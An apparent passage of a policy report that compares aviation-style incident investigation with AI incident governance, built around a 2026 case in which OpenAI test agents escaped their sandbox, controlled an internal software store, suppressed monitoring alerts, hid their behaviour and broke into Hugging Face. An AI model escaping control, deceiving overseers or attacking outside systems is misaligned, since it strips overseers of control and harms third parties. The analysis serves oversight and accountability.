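METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The main differences from its work at OpenAI are in scope and access. METR can examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

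Anthropic still decided to open the investigation and chose the investigator. No findings from the new investigation appear to be public yet. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, contains no report on the four incidents, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the Hugging Face report. Eight weeks from Anthropic's September announcement ended in early November, so METR may be using an extension or still negotiating the text.

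A separate arrangement gives METR a longer-term presence at Anthropic. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will use this access to assess risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices, and will publish the results. The update also set out criteria for choosing evaluators, who need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

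*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. This is a change from METR's earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. The review came out five days after the October announcement, but METR had agreed to it before the announcement.

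The stronger terms did not lead to a fuller public report. Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic and colleagues' review, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions at the top and lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

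The difference in access probably explains much of this. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later assessment drew on far more sensitive material. When investigators see more confidential evidence, their report will contain more that a company wants to remove. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have less evidence to check them against.

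Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A public investigator might sometimes accept that reason, because spreading such information could itself create risks. But under the NTSB's rules on trade secrets, Anthropic would have to justify the redactions to the investigator, who would decide.

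## Which incidents must be investigated, and with what legal powers

The type of event determines whether authorities open an aviation investigation, and the airline has no say. New AI laws in the European Union, California and New York deal mainly with reporting and much less with investigation.

### How an aviation investigation starts

Annex 13 requires a state to investigate every accident on its territory and any serious incident there involving an aircraft that weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. The state decides whether to investigate ordinary incidents.

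In the United States, an operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain listed incidents, such as a flight control failure, a fire in flight or a crew member becoming too ill to work. The operator must report these events even if it thinks they were harmless, and the NTSB then decides how thoroughly to investigate.

Deciding whether an event had a "high probability of an accident" takes judgement, so ICAO attaches guidance to the annex. Investigators ask whether the event could credibly have turned into an accident, and how many defences were left. They class it as a serious incident if few or no defences remained or only luck prevented an accident, and as an ordinary incident if several more defences would have had to fail.

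The NTSB has more discretion outside aviation. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it investigates only selected highway crashes, and freight train accidents only if they cause deaths or significant property damage. It can also investigate selected accidents that involve a recurring problem.

Judging events one at a time can miss a pattern across them. The NTSB counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the Washington airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had the data but did not act on the pattern before the 2025 collision.

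### Whether OpenAI's early warnings would have qualified

We can also ask ICAO's two questions about AI incidents if we define "accident" suitably. For the Hugging Face incident, it could mean agents breaking into another organisation's systems. The table applies the questions to three earlier events.

| Event in 2026 | Could it have led to a break-in? | Defences left | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
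| 26 May: agents reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face credentials | Yes | Few, because the agents were already outside | Serious incident, or an accident if using someone else's credentials counts as a break-in |
| 27 June: an alert led responders to agents' activity in the research network | Yes | Few, although responders may not have known this | Serious incident on everything OpenAI knew |
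| 4–5 July: agent activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents controlled the software store | Yes | Few, because the store was meant to limit the agents' access | Serious incident |

The 27 June alert is the hardest to classify. OpenAI reports that responders linked the activity to agents in a test, which were using the store as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. If the responders believed the remaining controls would hold, they could reasonably have called it an ordinary incident. But another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier, so those controls had already failed at least once. Anyone who knew both facts should have treated the event as a serious incident.

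The July outage is a clearer case, because agents had taken control of a system meant to restrict them. A duty to notify an outside authority might have helped, because someone would have had to gather what each team knew, including that on-call staff had identified the agents' message board eight days earlier.

Notification might not have prevented the intrusion. Agents broke into Hugging Face six days after responders discovered the takeover of the store, whereas the NTSB took almost six weeks after the Washington collision to issue its first urgent recommendations. An investigator also could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing, because in aviation that power belongs to the regulator.

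Hindsight makes these classifications easier too. In June there was no known precedent, and staff may not have thought a break-in at another company was credible. But they did know they were testing how well models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off.

### The NTSB's powers and resources

Federal law gives the NTSB several powers that nobody had in the Hugging Face investigation:

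- **Entry and inspection.** Investigators may enter the site of an accident and do whatever the investigation requires there. At reasonable hours, they may also inspect related records, processes and facilities.
- **Testing.** They may examine and test the aircraft, its engines and its equipment.
- **Subpoena.** The board can order witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over evidence. If they refuse, it can ask a federal court to enforce the order.
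- **Preservation.** The operator's duty to keep wreckage and records applies before anyone has requested them.
- **Priority.** The NTSB's investigation generally takes precedence over those of other federal agencies. The main exception is an apparent crime, where the FBI can take the lead.

With similar powers, an investigator of AI incidents could have questioned OpenAI's on-call staff under oath and obtained internal messages about the restart on 7 July. It could also have tested the locked main model under supervision.

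The NTSB had a fairly small staff of 416 on 30 September 2025, down from a peak of 445 in the 2024 fiscal year because of retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. With annual funding of $145 million, it handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones. It can cover so many because most are small, and a light aircraft accident needs far less work than an airliner crash.

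### What the AI laws require

The table compares the three main laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, while California's law and the EU's rules for general AI models already apply.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same definition as California's |
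| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Cause analysis | Required by the code | Not required | Not required |
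| Power to investigate | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model | The emergency office reviews reports, and the attorney general can sue | No counterpart to the NTSB's powers, but the attorney general can sue |
| Publication | Not required | An anonymised summary each year | An annual report by the new office |

#### The European Union

Annex 13 uses "serious incident" for an event that almost became an accident, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for one in which harm has already happened. The act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to people's health, serious and irreversible failures of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that this definition leaves out near misses.

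The act has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and for the most capable general models. A provider of a high-risk system must report to national authorities within two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and 15 days in most other cases. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, much as an airline may not disturb wreckage.

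Developers of the most capable general models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer has to include a root cause analysis and any failures of its safeguards.

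The code therefore comes closest to Annex 13 on timing and content, but the developer investigates itself and the public does not see the result. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, though its main task is to enforce the act, whether or not there has been an incident.

The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. If so, OpenAI had five days to report it from 20 July, when it learned that its models were probably responsible. But the act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption may cover the internal main model, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

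Some events fit none of the categories well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how the company's agents filled a German wiki. This was not clearly a security breach or serious harm, so the code's deadlines may not have applied. The article cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

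#### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
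4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour does not count.

O'Melveny, a law firm, summarises the fourth kind of incident as a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That summary makes the law look broader than it is, because it leaves out the exception for evaluations and the requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

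The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could plausibly apply. METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to hide their behaviour, which gives some basis for applying it. The exception for evaluations might not cover these attempts, because ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But it would be hard to show that the deception had materially increased a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the law's threshold for catastrophic harm at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

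Pho (2026) concluded in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the incident fell outside SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the gap a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the incident.

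Even a report on a qualifying incident could be very short. The law's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The state must review developers' reports, but the section gives it no power to question staff, inspect systems or demand transcripts.

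Members of the public can also file reports, which is useful because outsiders may notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But California is only required to review reports from developers.

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reveal problems earlier, but they are confidential, and a developer could leave out an event like the 27 June alert if it did not consider the risk catastrophic.

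New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline but uses California's definition, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face incident either. An earlier version set its own thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

### Subpoenas in a consumer protection case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand evidence from OpenAI without relying on SB 53. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI under a law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

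The complaint contains information that OpenAI's reports had not given the public. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

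No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, a subpoena alone gave the state little of what a safety investigator would need. The NTSB can also meet resistance, but its staff reach the evidence early, know what to ask for and work with the company's engineers from the start. The attorney general was looking for violations of the law, which gives a company more reason to limit what it hands over.

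### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Congress had enacted neither by early December, and both will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Three of the four reporting triggers apply even if no harm occurs: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. The bill would replace state rules on incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

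The loss-of-control trigger could have covered the early events at OpenAI. If the discovery on 5 July qualified, the report would have been due by 8 July, the day agents regained internet access and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. But the bill as introduced does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have argued that agents inside its own research network were still under its control.

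The Department of Commerce could also have done little to find out more. The bill requires incident reports to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves any other content to later regulations. It creates no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult to make without an investigation.

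The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down, suspend or slow a model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). Grounds would include at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, attempts by a model to evade shutdown, and other loss of control. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and set penalties of up to $20 million a day.

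Both bills would give the government emergency powers over models but would not create a permanent staff to investigate the causes of incidents. A regulator would want to know the cause of an incident before letting a suspended model back into use.

### Proposals for an investigation board

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that in September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct.

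They also suggest limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and cover only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several parallel investigations. But covering only one incident could cause problems, as METR and Redwood's narrow remit did. A board would need to look at earlier events when they help explain the incident.

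*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a different trigger. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

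This trigger could catch near misses without a list of every possible failure. If a developer had claimed that its test environment kept agents off the internet, the first successful connection would be an incident, even if the agents did nothing harmful. But the developer writes the claims, and vague claims would produce few incidents, so an outside body would have to check them first. Ortega's proposal also focuses on systems already released to the public, although he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

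Ortega would give one government agency the authority to investigate incidents and to require developers to improve their safeguards. In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA sets safety requirements. A combined agency could act faster, but it would sometimes have to judge its own earlier requirements.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews the literature on reporting systems and identifies seven design choices, including the policy goal and who submits reports. The goal affects most of the others. A system for emergency response needs a few facts quickly, while one meant to prevent repeat incidents needs an account of causes, which takes longer. SB 53's four-item form suits emergency response much better than prevention.

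### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misalignment on 16 September 2026, with reports on six incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI reports the case publicly within six business days.
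- **Minor investigation:** It reports within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** It takes longer, and may issue an initial notice first. This track is generally for complex cases that involve other organisations.

Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take the matter to senior leaders. Security or legal obligations can delay disclosure of the details on any track.

The framework covers more kinds of incident than the laws do. The six incidents include cases where models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials without permission or uploaded files to public websites, none of which would clearly qualify as a critical safety incident in California. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Its reports are also public, unlike the confidential reports required by law.

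But the framework is least specific about the incidents that matter most to outsiders. An event like the Hugging Face incident would probably go on the slowest track, because it involved another company. OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on, whether to disclose it and when the investigation is finished. An employee who is overruled can appeal only to the company's leaders.

According to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company had observed the behaviour in the six reports during the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI discovered that incident later, but deadlines do little good if the company takes months to notice an event.

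The severity levels OpenAI is developing for its own staff would cover attempts to get past boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing of other organisations' security. A legislator could make the same behaviours legal triggers for an investigation, since identifying them doesn't require counting deaths or damage.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried an investigation board for digital incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security established it the following year with members from government and private companies. The board was modelled partly on the NTSB but could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

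The board completed three reviews. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service in summer 2023. The hackers reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

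The review also led Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. It later told the board that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but did not correct its post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Neither Microsoft nor the board established how the hackers got the key.

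Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for the failures the report identified when he testified to Congress that June, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. The board achieved this without subpoenas, but Microsoft was under pressure as a major government supplier, and the victims included senior officials. An AI developer under less pressure might refuse to take part, and a board with no legal powers could do little about it.

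In January 2025, soon after President Donald Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, and never finished. The government had not re-established the board by July 2026.

Congress created the NTSB by law, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board existed only under an executive order. An AI board would need a statute to get its powers and to survive. Even then, it would face the same political pressures as the NTSB.

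### Objections to an AI investigation board

A small permanent board could investigate a few AI incidents each year and look for patterns in the rest. METR has already documented dozens of incidents, and California alleges more than 80 at OpenAI alone. Serious incidents may still be too rare and too different from one another to justify such a board. A new AI model can fail in ways its predecessor could not, while aviation has standard parts, procedures and more than a century of accidents to compare. However, the Cyber Safety Review Board produced useful work with only three completed reviews.

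Deciding what to count is harder. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and when an incident begins and ends. The Hugging Face case could count as one incident lasting from May to July, or as a separate incident each time agents got past their restrictions. Existing harm thresholds do not help much, because they range from ten to 100 deaths and the intrusion would have met none of them.

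A low threshold could overwhelm the people who receive the reports. Anthropic had to review millions of transcripts to find four serious incidents. Aviation deals with a similar problem by requiring reports of many events but investigating only some of them in depth. An AI law could likewise require a short report whenever agents gain unauthorised access to an outside system or take control of part of the developer's own infrastructure. The board would investigate every break-in at another organisation and choose among the rest using ICAO's two questions.

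The most serious practical obstacle may be hiring experts, because a board would compete for them with AI companies, which can pay far more than the government. A version of the NTSB's party system would help, and the board could hire outside researchers for particular cases, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

Money is a smaller problem. The NTSB's budget is about $350,000 per employee, so a board of 40 people would cost about $14 million a year at the same rate. Higher salaries could double that, and AI processing for ten investigations the size of METR and Redwood's would add about $4 million.

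Developers also worry that a board would expose trade secrets or help attackers. SB 53 addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law and leaving sensitive details out of the annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are only a few large frontier developers, the state may have to make that summary very vague to keep them anonymous. The public would learn much more if the state followed the NTSB, which publishes the report and withholds only particular trade secrets.

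## Separating the investigation from blame

A safety investigation under Annex 13 does not apportion blame or liability, and the state must keep it separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings that do. This separation was a recommended practice in the 2010 edition, and ICAO has since made it a standard. The rule restricts the safety investigators, but police, regulators and courts can still examine the same accident for their own purposes.

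The Tempe crash led to both a safety investigation and criminal proceedings. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. That November the NTSB published its finding of probable cause without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Another prosecutor charged the car's operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

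Several other protections are easy to confuse with this separation:

- **Immunity** shields someone from punishment or liability. A pilot who speaks honestly to the NTSB has no immunity, and may still lose a licence or face a lawsuit.
- **Anonymity** hides who supplied information. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation and removes names before sharing the reports. The system also offers a limited form of immunity, because the FAA usually waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.
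- **A blameless post-mortem** rests on a company's promise to its own staff. Etsy could promise not to punish its engineers, but it could not bind a court, a regulator or an angry customer.

Annex 13 calls for investigators and police to coordinate even though their work is separate, since both may need the same wreckage and recordings. If investigators suspect that someone deliberately interfered with the aircraft, they must make sure the security authorities know immediately.

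### What Annex 13 and American law protect

Annex 13 restricts the use of certain records outside accident and incident investigations. These records include witnesses' statements to investigators, cockpit and air traffic control recordings, private medical information, investigators' opinions about the evidence, and drafts of the final report. However, a state's designated authority can release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

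American law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. The agency's regulations apply this ban to the board's own report, which contains its analysis and probable cause, but not to the factual reports that individual investigators write.

If a family sues a manufacturer over a broken part, their lawyers can use an NTSB investigator's measurements of the part and hire an expert to argue that its design was faulty. They cannot tell the jury that the NTSB reached the same conclusion. The lawyers can also question the investigator under oath about the facts, usually only once and outside court, but the investigator must decline to give an opinion.

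The American ban applies only to suits for damages. Its wording does not cover a criminal trial or a state's request for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). The NTSB also publishes some material that Annex 13 would restrict, such as interview transcripts, so the Washington controller's remark about feeling "a little overwhelmed" is now public.

### Cockpit audio and the UPS docket

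Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The NTSB publishes a transcript of the relevant parts, but the law forbids it to release the audio. If the parties to a lawsuit need a recording for a fair trial, a court can let them hear it under an order that keeps it confidential.

WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban on releasing cockpit audio to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines flight 1141. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about the flight attendants' dating habits. The aircraft crashed moments later because the pilots had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly. The audio's release embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress then prohibited such releases.

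In May 2026 members of the public got round the ban by using AI to rebuild cockpit audio from images of sound frequencies. The audio was from UPS flight 2976, a cargo flight that crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing 15 people, including all three pilots. NTSB investigators had made the images while trying to identify an unexplained ringing on the recording, and the agency had put them in the public docket.

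Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that the images might be enough to recreate the audio. One of his followers, who knew nothing about audio, managed it in about ten minutes with AI tools. He did not post the result, but others posted theirs.

The NTSB temporarily took down all of its investigation dockets, which number in the thousands. By 30 May it had restored most of them, including the one for the UPS crash, but 41 were still under review. Homendy called the posts "disgusting" and urged social media platforms to remove them. She defended the ban as a way to protect privacy and the integrity of investigations, and to respect victims and their families. Manley agreed that the NTSB should not have published the images, but thought the audio made the pilots seem calmer and more professional than the transcript had.

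Homendy's reasons apply only in part to the transcripts of AI agents, which can contain users' data or employees' messages but not a dying person's last words. The technical lesson applies more directly. An AI developer that removes sensitive passages from a transcript also has to check that readers can't recover them from its charts and summaries.

### Just culture, and its absence from the EU's AI Act

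The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation occurrences defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but also does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Such a culture would normally protect a controller who loses track of a helicopter under a heavy workload, but not one who came to work drunk.

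Many cases are less clear. The safety researcher Dekker has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it lies. A manager, a prosecutor and a fellow controller may judge the same decision very differently.

The regulation gives this idea legal force. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain others must report listed events within 72 hours. Their employers may not penalise them for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Authorities may not use the reports to attribute blame or liability. Subject to their criminal law, states also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they know about only from a report.

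The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents but has no equivalent protection. The act does not stop an authority from using a company's incident report as evidence against that company. Still, the authorities that receive the reports must keep trade secrets confidential, and EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation.

The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, could make companies more cautious because courts could order them to disclose internal analyses of AI incidents. The directive covers software and lets courts order the disclosure of relevant evidence if a claimant has presented a plausible case. If a company does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

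The two reporting systems differ partly because of who reports. Aviation's rule mainly protects individual workers, who could lose their jobs over one bad decision. Under the AI Act the reporter is a company, which has lawyers and far more control than any one worker over the conditions that led to the incident. In the Hugging Face incident, the closest counterpart to an air traffic controller is the OpenAI employee who was on call on 27 June. Protecting that employee from dismissal for an honest account would be much easier to justify than protecting OpenAI from a lawsuit.

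### Lawyers in the investigation

American law does not give a developer's incident report protection comparable to that of an NTSB report. Companies often rely on legal privilege instead. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Both can extend to outside experts who help the lawyers.

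OpenAI has described the role of the security firm CrowdStrike in two ways. Its July statement called the firm an external adviser that was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of the incident, and the introduction to the August technical report has similar wording. But the report's section on the response lists CrowdStrike among the "third-party experts retained to assist counsel". CrowdStrike could have done both jobs. Companies use descriptions like the second when they want to be able to claim legal privilege, although OpenAI does not say there whether it has claimed privilege.

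Hiring experts through lawyers does not guarantee secrecy. After a 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its lawyers had arranged from a security firm. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The retailer Target had more success keeping documents secret after its 2013 breach because it ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers.

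Seeking legal privilege can also make an investigation worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could see the conclusions, and sometimes discouraged any written report. Privileged reports are usually closed to everyone outside the company, including other companies that could learn from them, whereas NTSB reports are public but have limited use in court.

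### Inquiries and lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

Members of both houses of Congress have questioned OpenAI in letters that combine fact-finding with the search for fault. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent the company 23 questions, with a deadline of 24 August. They requested the incident logs and information about "any potential negligence", and called on Congress to investigate OpenAI's "culpability" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI published its technical report two days after the deadline. The report answers many of the questions about timing but omits the logs and the exact prompt, both of which the members had requested.

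The Senate inquiry began with letters on 9 September from members of a Homeland Security subcommittee, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the next morning that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that he sent a letter, not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless, and the evidence for that charge came from OpenAI's own report.

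Both deadlines have passed, but neither Casar's group nor Hawley appears to have published any findings.

State officials and private groups have gone further:

- **Fifteen state attorneys general** told OpenAI in early August to preserve all its records of the breach, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported.
- **Alabama** announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) described the subject of the investigation as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which treats the main question as already settled. The legal basis is the state's law against deceptive trade practices.
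- **California** served its subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The case is at an early stage.
- **Delaware** has also served an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November. The state had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.
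- **Four non-profit groups** sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident but also covers other events, including some that involved Anthropic's models.

Other investigations of OpenAI are less closely connected with the incident or unrelated to it. The Next Web lists an inquiry by 42 attorneys general alongside the ones above, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* dates the subpoena to 12 June, a month before the intrusion, and says it covers advertising, personal data, minors and other matters. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that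 the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

California's lawsuit is the clearest example of a developer's disclosures becoming evidence against it. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited two of OpenAI's reports. The first, from early October, said that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The second, a later research report, found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI's spokesman pointed to the company's technical and independent reports as proof that it had been open about the problem.

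A lawsuit also selects and arranges facts differently from a safety investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", whereas OpenAI blames a rare combination of events. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own alert on 19 July led its responders to contact Hugging Face the next day. A safety investigator would have to resolve this difference, while California and OpenAI each have a reason to prefer one version.

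### The argument for protecting reports

The case for giving AI incident reports legal protection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People will describe a failure fully only if others cannot use their account to hold them liable.
2. Full accounts help to prevent similar failures.
3. The law should therefore protect the accounts.

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made aviation reports confidential and largely protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This shows that fear of punishment had kept many controllers silent. But the controllers were individuals describing their own work, and a company has other reasons to publish or withhold information, such as its reputation and its customers' demands.

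OpenAI's behaviour fits the premise only partly. It disclosed damaging facts without legal protection, including its response to the 27 June alert, but it had strong reasons to say something. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who was "not really sure" why any frontier developer would not monitor its agents' logs constantly. Anthropic also searched for incidents of its own and disclosed them without protection.

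But OpenAI's report doesn't give reasons for the decisions that could create liability, such as continuing the test in June and restarting cyber tests in July. The Next Web listed the restart among the main questions left for Hawley. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation for these gaps. Another is that OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and had not settled the answers. If the company publishes that review and again leaves out the reasons, fear of lawsuits will look like a more likely explanation.

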